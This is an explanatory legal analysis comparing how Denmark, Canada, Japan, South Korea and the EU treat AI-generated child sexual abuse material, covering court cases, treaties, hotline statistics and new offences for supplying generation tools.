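# How countries outside the UK and US legislate against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

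## Operation Cumberland and the legal problem of generated images

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that sexually depicts a person under 18. For most of the history of the laws against it, it consisted of photographs and film, so every picture was also evidence that someone had abused a child. A picture is no longer necessarily evidence of abuse, because AI image generators can produce realistic sexual images without a camera, sometimes of children who do not exist. Lawmakers in Canada, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Australia have had to decide whose image the law protects, which new acts are crimes, and what AI companies must do.

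Altered images and fully synthetic images raise different problems. An altered image is a sexual image made by digitally changing a picture of an identifiable real child. A fully synthetic image is a realistic generated image of a child who does not exist. An altered image harms a particular child, who can complain about it. A fully synthetic image has no such victim, so a legislature needs another reason to ban it.

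### The operation and the Danish trial

Operation Cumberland was one of the first international police operations against fully synthetic images. A Danish man ran an online platform where he distributed images he had generated. Users around the world made a "symbolic online payment", according to FBC News' *Two dozen arrested in international swoop* (2025). Danish police led the case with support from Europol, the EU's police agency, and most of the arrests came on 26 February 2025. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* gives Europol's totals as 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices, with police from Denmark and 18 other countries taking part.

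Danish police identified the paying subscribers and alerted the authorities where they lived. According to the Australian Federal Police release *Operation Cumberland* (2025), officers in Australia searched two men's homes, allegedly found child abuse material on their devices and charged both with possessing it. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. Police in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, arrested another subscriber.

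Europol said that a lack of national legislation had made the investigation "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* lists the powers that such a case calls for: orders to preserve data, orders to hand over account and payment records, searches, seizures, and requests for help from other states. Police can generally use these powers only to investigate a crime under their own law. Where buying or keeping a fully synthetic image is legal, they generally cannot use them to pursue a suspect identified by Denmark. The gap between 273 suspects and 25 arrests fits Europol's account, although thin evidence or slow police work could also explain it. Europol expected more arrests within weeks, but Denmark's National Special Crime Unit (NSK) still gives the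 figure as 25 in its annual report for 2025.

The same report corrects the date of the main suspect's arrest by Danish police. NSK dates it to November 2023, not November 2024 as Europol said, and the indictment likewise concerns what he possessed on 15 November 2023. The court received the indictment in November 2024, which may have caused the confusion.

Danish law covered him, though it took three courts to establish this. He admitted making and distributing 36,209 images but denied that this was a crime. Section 235 of the Danish criminal code prohibits sexual renderings "of persons under 18", and he argued that a generated figure is not a person. The district court in Randers, Retten i Randers (2025), rejected the argument in January 2025. Parliament had widened the section in 2003 to cover realistic images of children who do not exist, and the court held that the question is whether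 an image looks the same, or nearly the same, as a photograph. A rule that makes an image illegal because of what it shows is a depiction test. Its opposite is a real-child requirement, under which an image is illegal as CSAM only if it depicts an actual child.

On the final appeal, his lawyer argued more narrowly, according to B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026). He conceded that the drafting history showed an intention to ban such images. But the principle of legality requires that people can tell from the statute itself what is a crime, and he argued that nobody could here. The Supreme Court disagreed on 15 October 2026. According to Jyllands-Posten's *Dom stadfæstet* (2026), it added that courts sentencing people for possession or distribution should disregard whether the persons shown are fictitious.

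The lower courts had disagreed on that last point. The district court sentenced him to a year and three months, with all but three months suspended, and gave weight to the lack of proof that real abuse images had gone into the AI models. In June 2025 the Western High Court raised the sentence to 18 months, none of it suspended, though one of the six judges and lay judges would have kept most of it suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the High Court's sentence.

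The Danish parliament had meanwhile amended the section through a government bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af straffeloven, retsplejeloven og lov om Offerfonden* (2025), which added the words "or material that must be equated with it" after the reference to persons under 18. The convicted man made his images in 2023, under the old wording, so the Supreme Court's ruling implies that the amendment clarified an existing ban.

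### Three test cases

Countries draw their lines in different places, and three abstract cases make the differences easier to follow.

- **Case A:** someone makes an altered image of an identifiable child.
- **Case B:** someone makes a fully synthetic image and shares it.
- **Case C:** someone makes the same fully synthetic image, alone, and keeps it private.

Case A is the least disputed, and it is common enough that children report it themselves. Report Remove is a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. By the end of June the service had confirmed 268 reports as CSAM involving suspected fakes, according to ESCB,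 a local British safeguarding body. The reports cover all digital manipulation, not only AI-generated images.

Case C is the hardest. Some legal systems have a private-use exception for people who make certain material alone and keep it to themselves. In the United States, a federal appeals court reached a similar result on free speech grounds in August 2026. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that the court held that the constitution protects possession at home of generated images that depict no particular child.

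### Why punish case B?

The Danish defendant said at his trial that he did not really think there was a victim if the child does not exist. Police, prosecutors and child-protection groups have offered four answers to this objection, some stronger than others.

One argument against generated images is that they feed demand and lead some viewers on to abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it taken down, asserts in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that viewing can increase the risk that someone goes on to commit contact abuse, but the report cites no study for this. The defendant claimed that his images kept paedophiles away from real material. Retten i Randers, the Danish court, found no evidence for his claim, and no evidence ruling out that such images incite people instead. The study he relied on did not clearly support him either.

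Research on older material does not settle the matter. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) pooled studies of convicted online offenders, most of them CSAM offenders. About one in eight had an official record of an earlier contact offence, and about 2 per cent committed a new one during follow-up periods of up to six years. Men already in trouble with the law are a poor guide to viewers in general, and the figures cannot separate the effect of the images from the interests that led the men to them. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) found that reported child sexual abuse fell during a period when possessing CSAM was legal there, but this is a correlation in one country during a change of regime. The dispute therefore turns on who bears the burden of proof. The Danish court would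 not reduce a sentence on the basis of an unproven benefit, but a critic of the ban can answer that the harm is also unproven and that a state should not imprison people for it.

There is better evidence that realistic fakes hide real victims. Police who find an unknown picture have to ask whether there is a child to rescue. AFP officers say that it is getting harder to tell, and that generated material draws investigators away from children at risk. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, made a similar point about the volume of material in LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown*. In the Danish appeal, a police witness who had gone through the seized images judged all of them to be generated but could not rule out that some were photographs of real people, even though he knew from the outset that he was looking at AI output. The objection is that better detection might solve the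 problem while restricting liberty less, and that an image which never leaves its maker's computer wastes police time only if police have a reason to search that computer.

Another argument concerns training data. If a model learned from photographs of abuse, even a fully synthetic image derives in part from real victims. The prosecutor in Randers argued this but could not prove it. The district court found no basis for saying that the models had learned from real CSAM, and on appeal a police specialist could not say with certainty whether real children had been involved. The general concern is well founded. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) found more than 3,000 suspected items in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, and outside checks confirmed over a thousand of them. IWF analysts also report seeing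 new images of known victims, though these belong with case A. If case B were punished on this ground, guilt would depend on what a particular model was trained on, which the user may not know and the prosecutor often cannot show. The argument would also fail if a developer could prove that its training data contained no CSAM.

The remaining argument, which does not depend on facts about models or viewers, is that such material sexualises children whether or not it is generated. Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, makes this argument and adds that the material legitimises adults' use of children as sexual objects, according to its head of protection, Pernille Spitz, quoted in B.T. *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Riehle, 2025), a legal commentary on the operation, likewise says that fully artificial images contribute to the objectification of children.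 Critics reply that this is a harm to attitudes, which nobody has measured, and that the same reasoning would extend to drawings and novels. Danish courts limit the ban to images that could pass for photographs, which makes more sense if the concern is that investigators will mistake generated images for real ones than if it is the sexualisation of children as such.

The four reasons also apply differently to case C. An image that nobody else sees creates no market and rarely misleads the police. Only the possible effect on the maker, the origin of the training data, and the moral objection still apply, so a legislature can consistently punish B but not C.

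### How much of this material is there?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which in 2025 assessed 4,586 still images as realistic AI-generated CSAM, about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year. It also found 3,443 AI videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*), bringing the total to 8,029. That was 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The 154 per cent rise in IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) refers to reports to the charity that contained such material, which rose from 193 to 491, and one report can lead to any number of images.

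The charity counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it had found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The charity's own annual data give a slightly higher figure for 2025, but the six-month count exceeds that too. The new count covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes, so it is not comparable with the figure of 8,029.

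All these numbers count what one hotline found and judged criminal under British law. They don't show how many children are depicted, since one child, real or invented, may appear in a whole series, and they don't separate altered images from fully synthetic ones. They also don't measure how much material exists. The man from Randers had 36,209 images, including duplicates, nearly eight times the charity's count of stills for all of 2025. Denmark's own hotline figures have the opposite weakness, because they count reports rather than confirmed material. Red Barnet received 4,069 reports in the first half of 2026 from people who thought they had come across AI-generated material, according to Jyllands-Posten. Most such reports rest on a guess by the person reporting.

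### What the treaties leave open

Three treaties require their members to make CSAM a crime, but each gives them some freedom to exclude material depicting children who do not exist. In the two older treaties, much of this freedom comes from reservations, which are declarations that let a state join a treaty but opt out of a particular clause.

Article 9 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, covers three kinds of picture: those of a minor, those of a person who appears to be a minor, and realistic images representing a minor. A state may opt out of the second and third. The treaty's explanatory report places altered pictures of real people in the third group along with wholly computer-generated ones, so a state that opts out of both groups need not punish even case A under this treaty. A state may also opt out of the offences of procuring and possessing,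 and the production offence applies only to production for distribution.

The Lanzarote Convention of 2007, the Council of Europe's treaty on the sexual exploitation of children, is stricter. Article 20 allows a reservation for simulated representations or realistic images of a non-existent child, but only for producing and possessing them, so offering, distributing and procuring them remain criminal. A state could therefore exempt the Danish man's production of his images and his customers' possession of them, but not the sales and purchases.

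The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is looser still. Article 14 lets a state limit the offence to material that depicts, describes or represents an existing person. This option is part of the article, so a state can use it without making a reservation.

| Treaty | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 9 | State may opt out | State may opt out | State may opt out |
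| Lanzarote Convention, Article 20 | Must be a crime | Sharing must be a crime | State may opt out |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 14 | Must be a crime | State may leave it out | State may leave it out |

Of the three, only Lanzarote requires states to punish case B, so the gaps Europol complained of did not necessarily breach international law. Even within the EU, some member states do not criminalise AI-generated CSAM, according to IWF. The revision of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse addresses this gap. Outside the EU, countries have largely decided for themselves. Canadian law covers case B, while Japan's national CSAM statute still requires a real child.

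## Whether a real child must be depicted: Canada and Japan

Canada passed its CSAM law in 1993 and Japan passed its own in 1999, long before AI could generate realistic images. Canada's law covers depictions of children whether or not the child is real, so someone who shares a fully synthetic image faces up to 14 years in prison. Japan's CSAM statute does not apply to such an image because it requires a real child.

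### Canada's definition

Section 163.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) covers any visual representation, "whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means". It applies mainly when the representation shows explicit sexual activity involving a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18, or when its dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of the genital or anal region of a person under 18. Making or distributing such material carries one to 14 years in prison, and possessing or accessing it up to ten. Parliament's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2024) replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" but did not change the test.

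The words "depicted as" largely cover imagined children, but a defendant could still argue that a "person" has to exist, as the Danish defendant did in 2025. The Supreme Court of Canada had already rejected this argument in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001).

Police had found photographs of naked boys in John Robin Sharpe's possession, along with violent stories he had written about children. The courts of British Columbia held that the ban on simple possession violated freedom of expression. The government conceded that the ban limited this freedom, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the limit was justified. To do that, it first had to establish what the ban covered.

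Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, read "person" in the definition of visual material to include imaginary human beings. She did so because the evidence suggested that explicit material could harm children whether or not it showed real ones, and because technology had already made it hard to tell a real person from a computer composite. The test is what a reasonable observer would see, so the maker's intent doesn't matter.

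*Sharpe* also settled the dispute over who must prove harm in Canada. Parliament does not need scientific proof that possession harms children; a "reasoned apprehension of harm" is enough. The majority accepted four links between the material and harm: it distorts how offenders think about children, it feeds fantasies that lead some of them to offend, offenders use it to groom victims, and producing it involves abuse. Only the fourth requires the material to depict a real child. A Canadian court can therefore uphold a ban on fully synthetic images without knowing what data the model was trained on.

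### The private-use exception

The majority nevertheless thought the law went too far in two situations and read an exception into the statute for each. One protects written or visual material that a person creates and keeps alone, only for personal use. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity, such as those a teenage couple might make of themselves. Sealy-Harrington and Menuz list consent to the recording among its conditions. A generated image records no activity, so only the exception for self-created material could cover it.

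McLachlin's examples of self-created material were diaries and drawings. Nobody exploits a child to make them, they are unlikely to change the attitudes of the person who invented them, and banning them "falls perilously close to criminalizing the mere articulation of thought". The exception covers making as well as possessing the material, but ends as soon as the person intends to show it to anyone else. A defendant only has to point to facts that bring the material within the exception, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception does not apply.

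The other three judges would have allowed no exceptions. They reasoned that the harm comes from the message that children are suitable sexual partners, and that this message is the same no matter who made the picture or how. They accepted that nobody could measure such harm, but thought Parliament was entitled to infer it.

It is unclear how the exception applies to AI. A person who types a prompt has arguably not created the image "alone", since a company built the model and other people's pictures trained it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the user may not be the only one holding the image either. The reasoning in *Sharpe* is also harder to apply. A drawing comes from its maker's imagination, but a generator can produce pictures its user never imagined, in greater detail and in any quantity. If its training data included photographs of abuse, then children were exploited in the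 production. But the exception covers "any" visual representation and does not limit the tools used to make it. A defendant could argue that a photographer is still the author of a photograph even though a company designed the camera. *Sharpe* left such questions of interpretation to later courts. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material within Canada* (2025) lists two exceptions that remain for AI material, one for personal use and one for art.

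The art defence is narrower than it was when the court decided *Sharpe*, when artistic merit was enough. Section 163.1 now requires that the act have a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and pose no "undue risk of harm" to people under 18.

### How Canadian judges have sentenced

In April 2023 a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche, 61, for producing CSAM with deepfake software, in what the judge believed was the country's first such case. Larouche had pleaded guilty to possessing about 545,000 CSAM files, making some of them available to others and producing more than 86,000. The number produced is so high largely because the software split seven videos into individual frames, according to the Cour du Québec's *R. c. Larouche* (2023). Larouche had altered existing recordings of real victims, so his offence resembles case A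 rather than case B, although Global News' *Quebec man gets prison time for creating AI-generated child pornography* described the videos as synthetic.

Prosecutors asked for six years on the production charge, to deter others from using the technology. The defence asked for 20 months, because nobody had abused a child again to make the files. Judge Benoit Gagnon agreed that nobody had, but he rejected the 20-month sentence because Larouche had again violated the victims' image and, with it, their sexual integrity. He also worried that the technology could turn any child with a video on social media into a victim, and that police databases of known material do not recognise altered files.

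But Gagnon refused to impose an exceptional sentence. He wrote that the technology did not change the essence of the crime, and that it would be an error of law to punish one man disproportionately to frighten others. There was no evidence that Larouche had shared the altered files or meant to. Gagnon noted that sentences for production had historically run from 18 to more than 36 months, and sentenced Larouche to 42 months for it, as part of a total of eight years.

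Larouche apparently kept these files to himself, so he might have been able to rely on the exception in *Sharpe*, but no court had to decide this because he pleaded guilty. His case would have been weak because he worked from recordings that other people had made by abusing children. Someone who alters an innocent photograph of a neighbour's child and shows nobody has a stronger textual argument, because the exception as written does not exclude pictures of real people. But the rationale for the exception does not fit that situation, because McLachlin was protecting works of the imagination and required the consent of any other people shown in private recordings.

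A later ruling, the Alberta Court of Justice's *R v Hijazi* (2025), comes closer to case B. The offender had 4,088 images, almost all of them drawn or computer-generated, though the judgment does not mention AI. Justice Stirling called possession of such images grave because it helps to normalise abuse, but held that the sentence should be lower than for similar images of actual children. Prosecutors had sought 18 months in jail, but the offender received two years less a day under house arrest. The offender's youth, low risk of reoffending and history of being abused also favoured a lighter sentence, so it is unclear how much the type of image mattered.

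*Hijazi* contradicts a common account of Canadian law. *AI child pornography is here*, an article in the legal trade publication Lexpert, states that courts will sentence people for AI-generated material in the same manner as for "real" material. This fairly describes *Larouche*, which involved real victims. But at least one judge has disagreed where the images are fully synthetic, so the point is unsettled in Canada. Denmark's Supreme Court decided it the other way in October 2026.

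### Bills C-16 and C-34

Parliament has since made lenient sentences harder to obtain. The Supreme Court had struck down the one-year minimum sentences for possessing and accessing CSAM in *Senneville*. In *Supreme Court of Canada decision*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that had intervened in the case, called the result unsurprising but argued that the court could have done more to reflect the harm to victims. Bill C-16 restores the minimums and lets judges go below them only where the result would be grossly disproportionate, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). A defendant like the one in *Hijazi* would now have to meet that standard or persuade prosecutors to use the less serious form of the charge, which has a six-month minimum.

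The Parliament of Canada's page on the *Protecting Victims Act* (Bill C-16, 2026) records a House of Commons vote of 192 to 133 and royal assent on 18 June 2026. Most of the act took effect a month later. Its best-known provision on AI mainly helps adults. It extends the existing offence of sharing intimate images without consent to cover sexual deepfakes, and doubles the maximum sentence to ten years. Explicit altered images of children were already illegal under section 163.1. For children, the act adds an offence of threatening to distribute CSAM, which matters because a blackmailer can now make the picture instead of tricking the child into sending one. The changes the department lists do not alter the definition of CSAM, so the uncertainty about private use remains.

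A second bill, C-34, would impose safety requirements on social media and AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). An earlier online harms bill, C-63, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG in *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*. The firm thought C-34 unlikely to become law before the end of 2026. The bill was still before the Commons heritage committee in early December, when howardalaw (2026), in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, expected it to be changed.

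Canadian law clearly covers anyone who shares an altered image (case A) or a fully synthetic one (case B), although judges may punish B less severely. Case C is probably legal if a court accepts that a person who uses a generator creates the image alone, but the courts did not decide that question in the rulings discussed here.

### Japan's real-child requirement

Japan's Act on Punishment of Activities Relating to Child Prostitution and Child Pornography, and the Protection of Children, defines a child as a person under 18. Article 2 defines "child pornography" as photographs, electronic records and other items that visibly depict a child in one of three ways: engaged in intercourse or a similar act, involved in sexual touching, or fully or partly undressed in a sexualised manner. In the second and third cases, the depiction must also arouse or stimulate sexual desire. The definition has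 no equivalent of Canada's "depicted as" wording. The act's purpose under Article 1 is to protect the rights of children, which suggests that each offence requires a real child whose rights have been violated.

The 1999 act punished making and distributing the material but not keeping it. In 2014 the Diet, Japan's parliament, made it a crime to possess child pornography for the purpose of satisfying one's own sexual curiosity, punishable by up to one year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. It delayed the penalties until July 2015 to give people time to dispose of what they had. The new offence uses the existing definition, so it does not apply to images of children who do not exist.

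Japan's Supreme Court ruled on the definition of child pornography on 27 January 2020. A man had used computer graphics to make nude images of girls from photographs published decades earlier, and sold them online. He argued that his pictures were new works and that the girls had long since grown up. The court dismissed his appeal. It held that child pornography must depict a real child, not an imaginary one, but that the person shown need not still be under 18 when the image is made.

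For AI-generated images, the decision confirms that a real child must be depicted, but it also establishes that an image can qualify without being a photograph. The trial court had asked whether an ordinary viewer would recognise the picture as a faithful depiction of the real child in the source photograph, and only three of the 34 images in the case met that test. The Tokyo High Court eventually fined the man 300,000 yen.

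It is unclear whether Article 2 covers the most common kind of altered image, the fake nude that a nudify service makes from an ordinary photograph. The man in the 2020 case had reproduced children's bodies from photographs, whereas a nudify service keeps the child's face and invents the body. On one reading, Article 2 does not apply because the picture does not depict the child's body at all. On the other, it applies because viewers see an identifiable child, naked, and she suffers the same injury whichever parts are genuine. The second reading suits the purpose of the act better, but the court did not have to choose between them in 2020.

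### What other Japanese laws can reach

Under Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code, distributing obscene material is punishable by up to two years in prison. The article does not require a real person, so it can cover case B. But because it is meant to protect public morals rather than children, it has gaps. Distribution means supplying an unspecified group or a large number of people, so sending an image to one friend may not count. Producers generally avoid prosecution by blurring the genitals, whatever the apparent age of the person shown. Possessing obscene material is a crime only if the person intends to sell it.

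An identifiable victim of an altered image can turn to the offence of defamation under Article 230, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. Police have used it against people who published fake pornography of celebrities. The offence requires publication and normally a complaint from the victim, which is a lot to ask of a child whose classmates made the picture. It doesn't help where there is no victim to complain.

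Tottori prefecture went further in 2025 by amending its youth protection ordinance to prohibit making or supplying sexual images produced by processing a real young person's likeness with generative AI or similar technology. It later added an administrative fine of up to 50,000 yen. This is the most that national law lets a prefecture impose as a fine of this type, but it is small compared with the penalties in the national act. Because the ordinance refers to the child's appearance rather than the body, it covers images that combine a real child's face with an invented body. It still requires a real child, so it does not cover fully synthetic images.

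### The argument over widening the national act

Opponents of a wider definition in Japan have mostly been concerned about drawings. A 2013 bill to ban possession would also have required the government to study whether manga, animation and computer graphics contribute to offences against children. Cartoonists and publishers objected that the study would be a first step towards censorship. Opponents also argued that a law against abuse needs a victim, that without one the police would have to judge the apparent age of invented characters, and that artists would avoid legitimate subjects to be safe. The Diet dropped the clause before passing the amendment in 2014. The constitution guarantees freedom of expression, and the 2014 amendment includes a warning against infringing on artistic and academic work.

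Child-protection groups reply that the harm extends beyond the child depicted. The Japan Committee for UNICEF campaigned in 2008 for action against what it called quasi child pornography, including drawn material, arguing that it encourages people to see children as sexual objects. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged Japan in 2019 to criminalise sexual representations of people who appear to be children, however they are made. These arguments resemble those of the three judges in *Sharpe* who wanted no exceptions, and rest on the same unmeasured harm to attitudes.

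Generative AI gives reformers an argument they did not have in 2013. When a realistic picture might be AI-generated, the real-child requirement means that prosecutors must prove the child exists, and an offender with photographs of actual abuse can claim they are synthetic. Manga drawings do not raise this problem, so Japan could adopt a depiction test only for images that pass for photographs, as Denmark has done, without extending the law to cartoons. That would answer most of the free-expression objections, but not the objection in principle that a crime requires a victim. The national AI law that the Diet passed in May 2025 promotes AI research and use, contains no penalties and leaves the definition of child pornography unchanged.

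Under Japan's current national act, sharing an altered image (case A) is a crime if a court accepts that it depicts the real child. If the court does not, defamation law may still apply. Someone who makes such an image with no plan to share it falls outside the production offences but may still be guilty of possession. A person who shares a fully synthetic image (case B) risks prosecution only for obscenity, and making one and keeping it private (case C) is legal. Canada may well reach the same result in case C, but the protection there comes from the constitution, and Parliament would have to justify removing it. In Japan it follows from the wording of a statute that the Diet can amend.

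## New crimes of possession and tool supply: South Korea and the EU

South Korea and the EU have turned to new offences, while Canada and Japan mostly deal with generated images under laws older than the technology. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime to possess or view a fake sexual image of a real person. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed to punish people who build or supply AI systems for producing CSAM.

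### South Korea's 2024 amendment

In August 2024 South Korean journalists and victims exposed Telegram chat rooms, many of them organised by school or university, where members shared fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and relatives. Police received 1,202 reports of such crimes that year, up from 180 in 2023. At the time, Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, which dates from 2020, punished people who made such images only if they intended to distribute them, and it did not punish viewers.

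The National Assembly passed an amendment on 26 September 2024 that took effect on 16 October. The amendment removed the requirement of intent to distribute, raised the penalties, and made it an offence to possess, buy, store or view the images. The table compares prison terms under Article 14-2 with those under a separate statute, the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses (the youth protection act).

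| Conduct | Article 14-2 before the amendment | Article 14-2 now | Youth protection act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years, if intended for distribution | Up to 7 years | At least 5 years, or life |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |
| Possessing, buying or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years | At least 1 year |

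Under Article 14-2, a court can impose a fine instead of prison, except for distribution for profit. The maximum fine is 50 million won for making or distributing an image and 30 million won for possessing or viewing one.

Legislators disagreed until the last day over whether to include the word "knowingly" in the new possession offence. The Assembly's judiciary committee had added it to protect people who come across an image without realising that it is fake. Opponents argued that offenders would claim ignorance, and the full Assembly deleted the word before passing the bill.

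Prosecutors must still prove intent after the deletion of "knowingly", because Article 13 of South Korea's Criminal Act generally rules out punishment for people who were unaware of the facts that make their conduct criminal. But intent can include accepting a risk, so a person who suspects that a video is a fake made without the subject's consent, and watches it anyway, can be guilty. The word "knowingly" would have allowed such a viewer to argue that the law requires certainty. The deletion may matter little in practice, because the youth protection act uses the word for possession and viewing, and the police still bring cases under that act.

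### What the youth protection act already covered

Possessing fake sexual images of children was already illegal in many cases before the 2024 amendment, though much of the coverage gave the impression that it had been legal. The youth protection act had punished possession of sexual material depicting minors for years. In 2020, the Assembly raised the penalty to a minimum of one year in prison and made viewing such material a crime too. This followed the "Nth Room" case, in which men had blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold access to them on Telegram. The 2024 amendment to Article 14-2 therefore helped adult victims most.

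The two statutes also cover different material. Article 14-2 applies only when someone edits the face, body or voice of a real person, of any age, against that person's will. The youth protection act covers sexual material showing a person under 19, or a person or "representation" that viewers can clearly perceive as under 19. This definition depends on what the material depicts and includes drawings and animation, so it is broader than Denmark's rule on realistic images.

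South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld an earlier version of this definition by five votes to four in 2015. The majority accepted that sexual material showing imaginary children could contribute to offences against real ones. The dissenters found the wording too vague and the causal link unproven, and they objected that the law punished imaginary depictions as severely as recordings of real children. Canadian and Danish judges have since disagreed about whether fully synthetic images should be punished as severely as recordings of real children.

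In September 2023, the Busan District Court applied the definition to AI-generated images, sentencing a man to two and a half years in prison for generating about 360 realistic sexual images of children. He had not distributed them, so what he did is close to case C, which Canada may well permit and Japan does permit. South Korea's production offence has no private-use exception and does not require intent to distribute. Sharing a fully synthetic image (case B) is a crime under the same act if viewers can clearly perceive the figure as a minor.

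An altered image of an identifiable child (case A) can fall under both statutes, and the prosecutor's choice between them greatly affects the possible sentence. A person who makes one faces up to seven years in prison under Article 14-2, with no minimum, but at least five years under the youth protection act. The defence has some room to argue that the youth protection act does not apply to a child's face on a plainly adult body, since viewers might not clearly perceive a minor. This problem does not arise under Article 14-2, which depends on whose face is shown, regardless of how old the figure looks.

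### Most suspects are teenagers

These penalties look less severe given that most suspects are teenagers. South Korean police caught 682 people for fake sexual images in 2024, of whom 548 (about 80 per cent) were teenagers, including 104 under 14. In a crackdown from late August 2024 to the end of March 2025, they caught 963 suspects, including 669 teenagers (69 per cent). In the year to October 2025, the share of teenagers fell to roughly 60 per cent. These periods overlap. The figures also cover images of adults as well as children, so they do not show how many suspects had made or kept CSAM. The share of teenagers may have fallen because police are finding more adults, because schoolchildren have been deterred, or both.

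South Korea cannot punish a child under 14 as a criminal. A family court can order measures for those aged ten to 13, from supervision to two years in a juvenile institution. It can do the same for older teenagers if a prosecutor or judge sends the case there, and those tried as criminals receive special sentences with lower limits. The higher maximum for making an image is therefore largely irrelevant to the typical suspect. The new possession offence probably matters more, because it lets police investigate everyone in a chat room, including members who only watched.

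This wide reach is also a reason for caution. Many of the victims are teenagers too (about 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023), so the police often deal with two children from the same school. Supporters of tough penalties reply that the injury to the victim is the same whatever the offender's age, and that teenagers treated the images as a joke partly because the law did not treat them as serious. But a minimum sentence written for adult blackmailers is poorly suited to a 15-year-old who opened a file sent by a friend, and South Korea relies on prosecutors and family courts to distinguish between them.

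The 2024 amendment does not make building or supplying the AI tool a separate crime. A person who offers the tool as a service can be liable for helping its users, but prosecutors then have to connect the service to images that users made with it. The EU has decided to punish the supply of the tool itself.

### The EU's 2011 directive

An EU directive sets minimum rules that member states must write into national law, and nobody can be convicted under the directive itself. The EU's current directive on child sexual abuse, from 2011, defines "child pornography" in four parts. The first covers material that depicts a child in real or simulated sexual conduct, and the second covers depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The third extends both to people who appear to be children. The fourth covers "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct or of a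 child's sexual organs.

A fully synthetic image fits the fourth part most naturally, but the directive does not say explicitly that the child may be imaginary, whereas the Lanzarote Convention refers to a "non-existent child". A government therefore has some room to argue that a national law protecting only real children complies with the directive.

The directive also lets member states exempt someone who produces a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided that the person used no material from the other three parts of the definition to produce it and there is no risk of its spreading. This exception resembles the one that Canada's Supreme Court created in *Sharpe*, but the condition about source material is much harder to satisfy with AI. If a model's training data included photographs of abuse, a prosecutor can argue that those photographs were used to produce every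 image it generates. A defendant would answer that "used" refers to what the person worked from, not to what a company collected years earlier. The drafters did not have to choose between these readings in 2011.

Member states that adopted the exception may therefore have legalised case C, either entirely or only for models with clean training data. The exception might also cover an altered photograph of a real child that its maker keeps private. An ordinary photograph of a child is not pornographic material, so using one would not breach the condition. The outcome would depend on whether the altered image counts as a "realistic image" or as a depiction of the actual child.

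### How the new directive came about

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would have replaced the 2011 directive with a revised version. It extended the fourth part of the definition of child sexual abuse material from realistic images to "reproductions or representations", to clearly cover altered images and virtual reality. Its new crimes included running an online service to facilitate child sexual abuse, according to BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated tracker of legislation. The tracker's outline of the proposal lists no separate offence for AI tools.

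The member states' governments agreed their position on 13 December 2024, in the Council of the EU's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Child-protection groups were dismayed that it still allowed people to possess AI-generated material for personal use. Hannah Swirsky, head of policy at the Internet Watch Foundation, said in the charity's *EU Parliament leads the way in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that permitting synthetic material under any pretext "legitimises exploitation, hinders enforcement and sends the wrong message to victims".

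Of these three objections, the one about enforcement is the easiest to test. Police who find a realistic image on a computer have to establish that it is generated, that the owner made it, that no abuse material was used to make it and that it was never going to be shared. An exception that requires all this may protect few people and take up much of investigators' time. The other two objections are versions of the argument that the material sexualises children.

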